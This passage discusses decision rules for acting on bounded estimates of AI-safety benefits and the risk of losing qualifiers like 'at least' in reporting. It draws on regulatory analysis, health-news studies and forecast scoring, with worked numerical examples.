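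Nobody has comparable data on AI catastrophes. The closest parallel is cancer assessment at doses too low for any effect to show. Belzer points out that experience can seldom prove predictions at those doses wrong, but cancer assessors at least had a measured effect at high doses to extrapolate from. AI researchers can measure some of the steps that might lead to a catastrophe, such as whether a model helps novices with laboratory work, and could treat the uncertainty in those steps as reactor engineers do. For the remaining steps, a full probability distribution would mostly reflect the opinions of the people who supplied it.

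An official who knew that most of the EPA's deliberate errors were upward could also guess the direction of the bias more easily in a cancer estimate than in an AI risk estimate. AI risk estimates follow no common convention. Shulman and Thornley chose low figures for the benefits of prevention, while a company that builds a safety margin into its release threshold deliberately overestimates the danger.

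## Decision rules that use bounds without converting them

Several decision rules can use bounds directly, so an official who has only bounds does not have to turn them into a best estimate. Suppose a government can fund an AI safety measure that costs $100 million and brings benefits worth between $40 million and $900 million. The net result could be anywhere from a $60 million loss to an $800 million gain, so the bounds alone do not settle whether to act.

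### Break-even analysis

An official can use break-even analysis to find how likely the high benefit must be for the measure to be worth its cost. If the two extremes are the only possible values, and the high one has probability *p*, the expected benefit in millions of dollars is

40 + 860*p*.

This exceeds the cost when *p* is above 60/860, or about 7%. The official still needs to judge the probability, but only whether it is above or below 7%.

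If values in between are also possible, a soft lower bound can be enough. For example, a 14% chance of at least $500 million in benefits justifies the measure, even if the benefit is only $40 million otherwise.

*The Limits of Quantification* (Sunstein, 2014) recommends break-even analysis for benefits that agencies struggle to measure. One of its examples is a set of rules giving wheelchair users more room in public toilets. For toilets with doors that swing outwards, the costs exceeded the measurable benefits by $32.6 million a year. The Department of Justice expected 677 million uses a year, so the rule broke even if users valued the extra safety, independence and dignity at just under 5 cents a visit. For doors that swing inwards, the figure was about $2.20. It is easy to accept that these benefits are worth 5 cents a visit without studying the value of dignity, but $2.20 is more open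 to argument.

Ten years later, Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, applied the method to new technologies, including AI. The method gives a clear answer when the whole range of benefits lies above the cost, but it does not help when the costs and the benefits could each be anything from zero to $900 billion. The safety measure falls between these cases, since the method gives a threshold but does not settle whether to adopt the measure.

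In *Breaking Bad?*, the legal scholar Farber (2014) doubts that the bounds deserve so much trust. Agencies use break-even analysis when they are too uncertain to make an estimate, and he sees little reason to think they can still judge the highest and lowest values reliably. Officials tend to leave out rare disasters, such as a tsunami that causes a nuclear meltdown. Even a 1% chance of preventing $10 billion of harm would cover the safety measure's cost, but a 95% range would exclude that outcome.

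Farber also argues that break-even analysis encourages officials to treat a decision as a yes-or-no question. In Sunstein's simplified account of federal standards against prison rape, the standards cost $470 million a year and would break even by preventing fewer than 1% of prison rapes. Several commenters asked for stricter standards because the proposed ones passed so easily. The Department of Justice refused, on grounds Farber calls dubious. As with the limit on leaded petrol, passing by a wide margin did not show that the standards were strict enough.

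Farber adds that Sunstein offers no evidence that the method leads to better decisions than officials' unaided judgement. Revesz (2014), in *Quantifying Regulatory Benefits*, welcomes the method, provided it does not divert effort from measuring benefits.

### Worst outcomes and worst regrets

The maximin rule is to choose the option whose worst outcome is best. The worst result of funding the safety measure is a loss of $60 million, and the worst result of doing nothing is zero, so a decision-maker following the rule would not fund the measure, however large the possible gain.

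According to Sunstein, the philosopher John Rawls thought maximin reasonable when the chooser cannot assign probabilities, cares little about gains above the guaranteed minimum, and faces outcomes under the other options that are almost impossible to accept. The second and third conditions fail here, because a government would care about gaining $800 million and can easily absorb a loss of $60 million. In *Catastrophic uncertainty and regulatory impact analysis*, Farber (2022) lists runaway AI among the catastrophes whose probability may be impossible to quantify, but calls maximin a "blunt tool" when precautions are expensive.

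People usually invoke maximin in favour of precautions, but here it rejects a safety measure because the calculation counted only what the measure adds. A calculation that counts everything the government could lose can give a different result, depending on what is uncertain.

| What is uncertain | Worst total loss with the measure | Worst total loss without it |
|---|---|---|
| The danger: the harm is between $40 million and $900 million, and the measure prevents all of it | $100 million | $900 million |
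| The measure: the harm is $1 billion, and the measure prevents between $40 million and $900 million of it | $1,060 million | $1,000 million |

An official using maximin would fund the measure in the first case and decline it in the second, although the range of benefits is the same in both. The official therefore needs more information from an analyst than that range to apply the rule to total losses.

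Minimax regret does not have this problem. It picks the option whose worst shortfall from the best available choice is smallest. A government that acts loses $60 million if the benefit turns out to be $40 million, while one that does nothing misses out on $800 million if the benefit turns out to be $900 million. Acting has the smaller worst-case regret, so the rule favors funding the measure.

With only these two options, minimax regret amounts to comparing the cost with the midpoint of the range, $470 million. Given a lower bound of $40 million, officials who follow the rule will fund the measure whenever the upper bound is above $160 million, however unlikely that upper bound is. An advocate therefore only has to persuade them that a benefit above $160 million is possible.

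If the government can fund part of the measure, and the benefits shrink in proportion, the rule divides the money. Manski's formula for dividing a population between two treatments gives a funding level of 800/860, or 93%, which reduces the worst regret from $60 million to about $56 million. He compares such a division to not putting all one's eggs in one basket.

Minimax regret also has a well-known flaw: adding an option nobody would pick can change the choice between the others. Suppose a third option would gain $745 million if the safety measure does badly and lose $10 million if it does well. The worst regrets are then $805 million for the measure, $800 million for doing nothing and $810 million for the new option. The choice switches from the measure to doing nothing, even though the payoffs of both are unchanged.

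Farber prefers rules that take a weighted average of the best and worst cases, with the weights reflecting how pessimistic the decision-maker is. Such a rule supports funding the measure unless the worst case gets more than 93% of the weight. He thinks these rules discourage officials from ignoring extreme outcomes, but acknowledges that interest groups might exaggerate their scenarios. That is a serious risk with AI, since some people expect it to cause human extinction and others expect enormous wealth.

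### Narrowing the range openly

These rules take the range as given, while Manski's work on partial identification is about how to derive it. A quantity is partially identified if the data and assumptions narrow it to a set of possible values but not to a single one. Manski recommends starting with the range that follows from the data and the most believable assumptions, then showing how each stronger assumption narrows it.

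His simplest case involves missing data. To adapt it to AI, suppose a company reviews 1,000 suspicious conversations with its model. It can classify 800 of them, and 80 of those are attempts to cause harm. The share of all 1,000 that are attempts to cause harm is then between 8%, if none of the other 200 are, and 28%, if all of them are. The table shows what further assumptions add.

| Assumption about the 200 unclassified conversations | Share that are attempts to cause harm |
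|---|---|
| None | 8 to 28% |
| At most three times as likely to be harmful as the classified ones | 8 to 14% |
| Exactly as likely to be harmful as the classified ones | 10% |

Reviewing 100,000 conversations would not narrow the first range if reviewers still could not classify a fifth of them. Manski's "Law of Decreasing Credibility" holds that conclusions become less believable as the assumptions behind them become stronger. The 10% figure is the most precise, but it depends on an assumption that is probably false, because people trying to cause harm have a reason to make their conversations hard to classify.

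Combining several ranges for the same quantity can give a narrower one. In one of Manski's examples, the data on three doctors' patients put the chance of survival at 40 to 70%, 20 to 60% and 50 to 100%. If the true chance is the same for all three groups, it must lie between 50 and 60%, the only values in all three ranges. The narrowest range, 40 to 70%, doesn't affect this result.

Reporting assumptions this way also shows which ones matter to a decision. Reducing the upper bound on the safety measure's benefit from $900 million to $500 million would not change the choice under maximin or minimax regret. Raising the lower bound from $40 million to $110 million would settle the decision under any sensible rule, so debate should focus on the assumptions behind the lower bound.

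Manski uses regret to criticise how researchers test hypotheses. They usually accept a 5% chance of approving a treatment that does not work and a 10 to 20% chance of rejecting one that does, without considering how much each error costs. Suppose a study with error rates of 5% and 20% decides whether the government funds the safety measure. If the benefit is $40 million, the average loss from wrongly funding it is 5% of $60 million, or $3 million. If the benefit is $900 million, the average loss from wrongly rejecting it is 20% of $800 million, or $160 million, so the conventional rates allow a higher chance of the more costly error.

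Several dozen groups run their own climate models, and nobody can show which is best, so analysts usually combine them into a single projection. Manski and two colleagues instead kept every credible model and used minimax regret to choose a policy. AI forecasters could treat competing timeline models the same way. But the method covers only the models included, and Manski accepts that decision theory has no answer to possibilities nobody has thought of.

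### Sets of probabilities

The statistician Peter Walley developed an approach called imprecise probability, which replaces a single probability distribution with a set of them. It falls between maximin and minimax regret, which use no probabilities, and expected value, which needs exact ones. It represents "at least a 10% chance of the high benefit" as the set of all distributions that give the high benefit a chance of 10% or more. Under each of these, the safety measure's expected gain is at least $26 million, so the government should fund it.

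The choice is harder if experts put the chance anywhere from 2 to 30%. The average result then runs from a loss of $43 million to a gain of $198 million, and the main rules for choosing give different answers:

- The most cautious rule compares the lowest expected value of each option, and declines the measure.
- Walley's rule, called maximality, rejects an option only if some other option has a higher expected value under every distribution in the set. It rejects neither funding the measure nor doing nothing.
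- A rule from the philosopher Isaac Levi, called E-admissibility, keeps every option that is best under at least one distribution. It also leaves both options open.

Walley's and Levi's rules can differ when there are more than two options. Suppose the government could also buy a half-sized version of the measure, with half the benefits, for $55 million. This version beats the full measure if the chance of the high benefit is below 5.8%, and beats doing nothing if the chance is above 8.1%. Walley's rule therefore keeps it, but Levi's rule rejects it because either the full measure or doing nothing is better at every probability.

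Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026) apply this branch of mathematics to AI policy in *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*. They study how to design rules for companies that try to evade strict regulation to save on development costs.

Critics object that rules that leave options unranked do not tell an official what to do. A defender can reply that the evidence favours neither option, and that an official who picks one should admit to using some other reason. This reply is honest, but it does not help the official choose.

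The other main objection is that the rules can make people inconsistent over time. Suppose an official knows that the chance of the high benefit is exactly 20%, in which case funding the measure gains $112 million on average. An adviser is about to answer "yes" or "no", each with a 50% chance, and the official has no idea how the answer relates to the truth. After either answer, the chance of the high benefit could be anything from 0 to 40%, so an official who follows the most cautious rule will decline the measure. Before the adviser answers, the same official wants to fund the measure and would pay up to $112 million to avoid hearing the answer.

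One remedy is for the official to choose a complete plan in advance, such as funding the measure whatever the adviser says, and stick to it. This works only if the official can make a binding commitment.

### Acting in stages

A regulator can sometimes follow a cautious rule without binding itself in advance. The MIT economist Sanguanmoo (2025) studied how a regulator should treat an uncertain technology if it judges each policy by the worst that could happen. The best policy limits how much companies may use the technology, charges no extra tax on use below the limit, and moves the limit as evidence arrives. Among the policies that guarantee the best worst-case result, it is the only one a regulator can carry out without binding itself in advance.

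*The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) also favours plans that adapt, and recommends Robust Decision Making, a method for finding plans that work acceptably in many possible futures instead of planning for the most likely one. It argues that AI companies' safety policies control release decisions inside one company well, but lack outside warning signs and responses agreed in advance.

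Acting in stages can help in this example. Suppose a $10 million trial would reveal whether the benefit is $40 million or $900 million, and the government would then fund the full measure only if the benefit is high. The worst regret from running the trial is $10 million, compared with $60 million from funding the measure immediately. In expected value, the trial beats doing nothing if the chance of the high benefit is above 1.25%, and it beats immediate funding unless that chance is above 83%. Maximin still favors doing nothing, because the trial could lose $10 million. These results assume that waiting for the trial does no harm, which may be false if AI is advancing quickly.

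### The Bayesian answer

Bayesians believe that a person should always form a single probability distribution, update it as evidence arrives, and choose the option with the highest expected value. They treat a bound as one piece of evidence about the quantity's value. The table gives the expected benefit of the safety measure under several distributions that fit the range.

| Distribution | Expected benefit |
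|---|---|
| Every dollar value in the range is equally likely | $470 million |
| The logarithm of the benefit follows a bell curve, with 5% of the probability beyond each end of the range | $297 million |
| Every value of the logarithm in the range is equally likely | $276 million |
| A 95% chance of $40 million and a 5% chance of $900 million | $83 million |

The first three distributions support funding the measure, but the last does not. Two of the four treat all values as equally likely, one on a dollar scale and the other on a logarithmic scale, and their expected benefits differ by almost $200 million. Sunstein calls it arbitrary to assume equal probabilities just because nobody knows the true ones.

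A Bayesian would also ask why somebody offered the bound, because the same upper bound can be much stronger evidence from some sources than from others. Suppose that 5% of safety measures of this kind are worth $900 million and the rest are worth $40 million. With no other information, the government should decline to fund one. Now suppose an advocate claims that the measure could be worth as much as $900 million. If advocates always say this about the measures worth $900 million and also say it about half of the others, the chance that this measure is worth $900 million rises to 9.5%, which is enough to justify funding. If they say it about 80% of the others, the chance rises only to 6.2%, which is not enough.

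The usual objection is that people invent these probabilities. Sunstein asks whether the chance that AI will do horrific harm within 50 years is 10%, 20%, 40% or 60%, and on what basis a Bayesian could say. Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, similarly object that researchers dealing with missing data commonly have little credible basis for choosing a prior (the distribution they hold before seeing the evidence).

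Bayesians reply that a decision implies a probability even when nobody states one. If the two extremes are the only possible values, a government that wants the highest expected value and declines the measure is behaving as if the high benefit has a chance below 7%. Sunstein answers that his two Labrador retrievers also behave as if they had assigned probabilities to strangers and cars, which does not make those probabilities a sound basis for policy. He is right that a choice does not justify the probability it implies, but a government that knows the implied probability can ask whether anyone would defend it.

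### Why the best-looking option disappoints

The Bayesian approach also corrects an error that arises when a funder compares many options. *Valuing Winners* (2026) credits Smith and Winkler (2006) with identifying the "optimizer's curse", which is that the option with the highest estimate tends to be worth less than its estimate. This happens even if the estimates are correct on average, because the highest one is likely to have erred upwards. Suppose ten safety measures are each worth $100 million, and the errors in their estimates follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of $50 million. The highest of the ten estimates will average about $177 million.

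*Decision System Engineering* (2026) cites a review of the evidence on the winner's curse, a related effect in auctions that has cost bidders a lot of money. In a 1969 sale of oil leases in Alaska, the winning bids totaled $900 million and the second-highest bids totaled $370 million. In classroom auctions of a jar worth $8, the average winning bid was $10.01.

The Bayesian correction moves each estimate towards the average for similar options, and moves more uncertain estimates further. Suppose safety measures are worth $100 million on average, with a standard deviation of $50 million. One measure has an estimate of $250 million with a standard error of $50 million, and another has an estimate of $500 million with a standard error of $150 million. The corrected values are $175 million and $140 million, so the measure with the lower estimate is the better choice. A funder who ranked measures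 by their upper bounds would make the opposite choice.

The correction depends on knowing what similar options are worth. Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues (2025) work at Meta, which runs online experiments on a large scale. In *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, they warn that even there the results are sensitive to the prior, and they propose adjusting the correction for each experiment to reduce the problem. Funders of AI safety have no comparable record of past results.

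The choice of prior can change the decision on the $100 million measure. The bell curve in logarithms from the table gives an expected benefit of $297 million. When it is combined with a prior of equal spread, the result depends on the median benefit of similar measures. If that median is $50 million, the expected benefit falls to $122 million and the government should still act. If it is $25 million, the expected benefit falls to $86 million and the government should decline. The decision changes at a median of about $34 million, so a break-even analysis of the prior can show whether disagreement over it affects the decision.

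The best correction also depends on the funder's aim. *Valuing Winners* finds that the best method differs between aims such as estimating the chosen option accurately and keeping regret low.

### What each rule needs from the bound

The rules agree whenever the whole range is above the cost or the whole range is below it. In the example, the range spans the cost, and the rules require different information from whoever supplies the bounds.

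| Rule | Choice in the example | What the supplier has to provide |
|---|---|---|
| Break-even analysis | Act if the chance of the high benefit is above 7% | Both bounds, and enough evidence to compare a probability with 7% |
| Maximin | Decline | The worst result of each option |
| Minimax regret | Act | Both bounds, especially a believable upper one |
| Imprecise probability | Unranked under Walley's rule if the chance could be on either side of 7% | The range of probabilities that the evidence allows |
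| Expected value | Act, unless nearly all the probability is near $40 million | A full distribution, and an account of how the option was selected |

Under maximin, an opponent of the measure can block it by describing one plausible way it could fail, while under minimax regret, a supporter can save it by describing one plausible way it could succeed spectacularly. A single extreme case is less able to change an expected value, as long as someone asks how probable the case is.

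Maximin and minimax regret handle soft bounds badly because neither rule can use the probability that a bound holds. Suppose a different measure costs $100 million, has at least a 90% chance of bringing $120 million or more in benefits, and never brings less than zero. Its expected benefit is at least $108 million whatever the exact distribution, so it is worth funding on average. Maximin ignores the 90% and rejects the measure because the benefit could be zero.

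## How qualifiers get lost and how to report a bound

To apply the rules in the previous section, an official needs to know that a figure is a bound and whether it is an upper or lower one. That information is often lost before the figure reaches the official.

People drop the words "at least" for ordinary reasons. Writers of summaries and headlines have to shorten the sentence, and "at least" looks like padding. People who cite the summary never see the original wording. Someone filling in a spreadsheet types 16 because "at least 16" would break the formulas. Someone comparing two figures assumes they are the same kind of number, as Ord did when he measured Shulman and Thornley's minimum ratio of 1.6 against the bar for funding. The headline writer may know that 16 is a minimum, but the person with the spreadsheet may have no way to find out.

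### "At least six weeks"

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive announced a delay to the initial training of the company's next model. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, gave its length as "at least six weeks". The words "at least" matter because the company will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its safety progress by January, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

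Amodei left "at least" out of his next sentence, which calls "a six-week delay" very substantial. That was harmless, because if six weeks is substantial, so is any longer delay. StanislavKrym (2026) quoted the whole paragraph but left "at least" out of the title, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. AiSeek's news summary, *Anthropic pushes next model's pre-training from November to January* (2026), gives the delay as just "six weeks" in its box of key figures.

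The day after the announcement, Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, used the figure to argue that the delay would achieve little. He described it as "6 weeks" and reported that, in the AI Futures Project's model, it postpones the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, an estimate he thinks is slightly too low. The missing qualifier could matter here, because a minimum length for the delay cannot show that its effect is small.

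In this case they probably don't change the conclusion. Lifland compares a training delay with a 14-day wait before using each new model for AI research, which he expects to delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks. If the effect of a training delay is proportional to its length, Anthropic would have to delay training by 28 to 42 weeks to have the same effect.

A second figure from the same essay lost its upper end. Amodei proposed that all frontier companies wait "60 to 90 days initially", and that an agency could later increase the period substantially. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) gives the full range in its opening sentence but only the lower end in its title. Gould and Bostock also calculated that a 14-day wait would delay artificial superintelligence (ASI) by 37 days. A straight line through their two results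 gives a delay of about 184 days for a 90-day wait. This is far less than the "extra year or two" that Amodei had hoped for, so their main point stands, but a reader who remembers only the title would underestimate the delay from a 90-day wait by almost a third. Lifland kept the range throughout, and reported that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months.

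### Caveats in health news

The best measurements of lost qualifiers come from health news, and they concern a different qualifier, the warning that a correlation may not show a cause. *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths et al., 2016) compared 996 press releases from journals and British universities with the corresponding papers and news stories. Only 14% of the releases about correlational research contained this warning. It appeared in 46% of the resulting news stories when the release included it, and in 10% when the release did not.

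Journalists seldom added a caveat of their own, and when the press release included one, they left it out about half the time. Caveats did not seem to reduce coverage, since 63% of the releases with a causal caveat were covered, compared with 47% of those without. But this was an observational study, and press officers who write careful releases may differ in other ways that affect coverage.

*Claims of causality in health news* (Adams, Challenger and colleagues, 2019) reports a randomised trial with nine British press offices. The researchers took 312 press releases shortly before publication and, for about half of them, suggested adding a statement on whether the study could show a cause. Such a statement appeared in 15% of news stories on the releases that received the suggestion and 10% of stories on the others, a difference that chance could explain. The trial was a weak test because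 many releases in the comparison group already had the statement, and the offices rejected 45 of the 111 suggestions they received.

The qualifier appeared in 20% of stories when the final release included it and in 0% when it did not. That comparison is no longer randomised, but it fits the earlier finding that a qualifier missing from the release almost never reaches the reader. It also suggests that most stories omit the qualifier even when the release includes it.

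Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2019) replicated part of this work in *The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases*, using British university releases from 2014 and 2015. When a release overstated a causal claim, 82% of news stories did too, compared with 16% when it did not. The link also held for claims about people based on animal research, but not for exaggerated health advice. The replication did not cover caveats. Bratton and colleagues found no sign that exaggeration attracts more coverage, though they cite a Dutch study in which exaggerated releases were 1.5 times as likely to make the news.

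### How a hypothesis became a fact

*How citation distortions create unfounded authority* (Greenberg, 2009) traced one medical claim through 242 papers and the 675 citations between them. The claim was that β amyloid, a protein known from Alzheimer's disease, is produced in and injures the muscles of people with the muscle disease inclusion body myositis. Of the citations to original data, 94% went to four papers whose data supported the claim and 6% went to six papers whose data weakened or contradicted it.

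Some of the citing papers also changed the wording. One paper had suggested that deposits of the protein "may represent early changes" of the disease, and a later paper cited it for the unqualified statement that the deposits come before other damage. Greenberg found 37 citations supporting this idea about timing, nine of which were to papers that contained nothing about timing. In another case, researchers had found no sign of the protein in three of five patients and only a few affected fibres in the other two. Three later papers cited this result as support for the claim.

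Few people would have noticed, because most citation chains ran through review articles that contained no data. 95% of the chains passed through four reviews by one research group. Greenberg found the same distortions in grant applications to the US National Institutes of Health, where applicants sometimes used them to justify funding requests.

This study covered a single claim, and a second investigator checked the extraction for only 17% of the papers. It shows how "may" can turn into "does", but not how often this happens. People can drop the "at least" from a lower bound in the same way, especially when they cite a review or a blog post instead of the original calculation.

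### Anchors and probability words

A bound can also influence a reader who remembers that it is a bound, through what psychologists call anchoring. *Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974) describes an experiment in which people watched a wheel of fortune stop at a number and then estimated the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. The median estimate was 25% among people who had seen the wheel stop at 10, and 45% among those who had seen it stop at 65.

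Anchoring has replicated well. *Investigating Variation in Replicability* (Klein et al., 2014) tested four anchoring questions on more than 6,000 people in 36 groups and found strong effects on all four. The anchors were bounds. For example, some participants read that San Francisco is more than 1,500 miles from New York, and others that it is less than 6,000 miles away, before everyone estimated the distance. Both statements are true, but people who had read the lower bound gave lower estimates.

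This is partly rational, since people rarely say "more than 1,500" when they know the answer is nearly twice that. But a reader who expects a lower bound to be close to the truth will be misled when the writer has deliberately set it far below. The participants were answering trivia questions, so the effect could be smaller for a specialist considering an AI risk estimate.

Readers can also misinterpret words that express confidence in a bound. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) uses "very likely" for a probability above 90%. Budescu and colleagues (2009) asked people what probabilities sentences from its reports conveyed, and the answers were typically closer to 50% than the panel intended. They found the same pattern in 2014 with 25 samples from 24 countries. Printing the numerical range next to the words brought readers closer to the intended meaning. Someone who writes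 "very likely at least 16 hours" should therefore add the percentage.

### What to report with a bound

The table lists five things to report, with an invented example. A company is considering a monitoring system that would cost $10 million a year and stop some of the attacks people attempt with its model.

| What to report | Invented example | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Direction | The damage prevented is *at least* $30 million a year | "Conservative" could mean too high or too low |
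| Confidence | About 90%, by the team's judgement | Readers can't calculate an expected value from a soft bound without it |
| Decision it was built for | Whether to install the system, not how large to make it | A figure that is cautious for one choice can be reckless for another |
| Inputs shaded, and by how much | 200 attacks instead of 300; 30% stopped instead of 50%; $0.5 million of damage each instead of $1 million | Shading multiplies, and readers may want to undo it |
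| Best estimate, or a refusal to give one | $150 million a year | Otherwise readers will use the bound |

Multiplying the shaded inputs gives 200 × 0.3 × $0.5 million, or $30 million. Multiplying the unshaded inputs gives 300 × 0.5 × $1 million, or $150 million, which is five times as much. The $150 million is the expected value if each unshaded input is an expected value and the three are independent.

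The bound is enough for the decision it was made for. Even if the system prevents nothing in the remaining 10% of cases, its expected benefit is at least $27 million, and it costs $10 million. But suppose the company can afford only one project, and another with the same cost has an expected benefit of $60 million. Someone who compares the $30 million bound with that $60 million picks the other project and gives up $90 million a year in expectation.

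If the team has no defensible best estimate, it should write "no best estimate" and give the reason, for example, that nobody has measured the share of attacks the system stops. In a spreadsheet, the bound and the best estimate should have separate columns. Formulas that use the best estimate should return an error when it is missing, so that nobody uses the bound by accident.

The health news results suggest putting the most important items in the same sentence as the number, as in "at least $30 million a year (90% confident), with a best estimate of $150 million". Whoever writes the summary may never open an appendix. Timing matters too. Thornley's paragraph with a higher ratio and Karnofsky's essay on bounding both came out when the original numbers were already circulating.

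The evidence for this standard is indirect. Budescu's results support stating the confidence as a number, and the press release studies support putting it early, but none of this research tested whether officials make better decisions when they receive all five items.

### Scoring intervals and bounds

A forecaster who gives both ends of a range can receive a score once the answer is known. Gneiting and Raftery, in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (2007), describe the interval score. For a range from *l* to *u* that should miss the truth with probability α, the score is

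(*u* − *l*) + (2/α) × (the distance by which the truth falls outside the range).

Lower scores are better. The first term penalises wide ranges and the second penalises misses. Over many forecasts, people do best by reporting the range they really believe.

Cotra's time-horizon forecast of about 15 to 40 hours is a 60% range, so α is 0.4 and the penalty is 5 points for each hour the outcome falls outside the range. The table compares this forecast with two invented ranges for two possible outcomes.

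| 60% range | Score if the answer is 27 hours | Score if the answer is 60 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 15 to 40 hours | 25 | 125 |
| 10 to 80 hours | 70 | 70 |
| 5 to 20 hours | 50 | 215 |

A lower bound by itself has no width, so there is no penalty for setting it too low. If the only test is whether the bound held, "at least one minute" scores better than "at least 15 hours" because it is almost never wrong. A forecaster whose lower bounds have all held may have set them all too low to be useful.

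The remedy is to attach a probability to the bound. If a lower bound should hold 80% of the time, the scorer can give 0.2 penalty points for each hour the true value is above it and 0.8 for each hour the true value is below it. With a true value of 27 hours, a bound of 15 hours scores 2.4, a bound of 1 hour scores 5.2, and a bound of 40 hours scores 10.4. This is the percentile rule for unequal losses, applied after the event. To get the interval score, the scorer does the same calculation for both ends of the range, adds the results and rescales the sum.

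Neither score helps much with a bound on the probability of a single event. Karnofsky's "at least 10%" for transformative AI by 2036 is consistent with it arriving by then or not. A forecaster would need to make many such claims before anyone could check them. If only 2 of 100 events with a stated chance of at least 10% took place, the bounds were too high. If 60 did, every bound could have been correct but too low to be of much use.

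### Whether to publish at all

Some critics think a number that needs this many qualifications is better left unpublished. In the argument over Cotra's forecast, a market analyst recalled a 2015 report on how large the market for carbon fibre car parts would be in ten years. Reasonable assumptions gave answers that differed more than a thousandfold. The analyst persuaded the company not to publish an estimate, and instead explained why the answers differed and described possible developments and how to respond to each.

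That works when readers can prepare for several outcomes without knowing how likely each is. But a government setting a budget has to choose an amount, and if it has no published figure it will use another, perhaps zero. Radiation experts who refuse to calculate deaths from tiny doses also run the risk that people will assume there are none.

Which side is right depends on what readers would have used instead. In the monitoring example, a manager who would otherwise assume no benefit gains from reading "$30 million", even without the "at least", because that figure is enough to justify the system. A manager who had guessed $100 million but defers to the published figure is worse off, because they now rank monitoring below the $60 million project instead of above it. Yudkowsky similarly complained that Cotra's median displaced estimates he considered better.

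Publishing the best estimate next to the bound helps both managers, so a writer who has a best estimate has little reason to withhold it. A writer who doesn't have one can still publish the range and the break-even point, which here is $10 million of damage prevented a year. Many readers will remember only one number, so if people will use a figure in many different decisions, the headline number should usually be the best estimate, with the bound after it.
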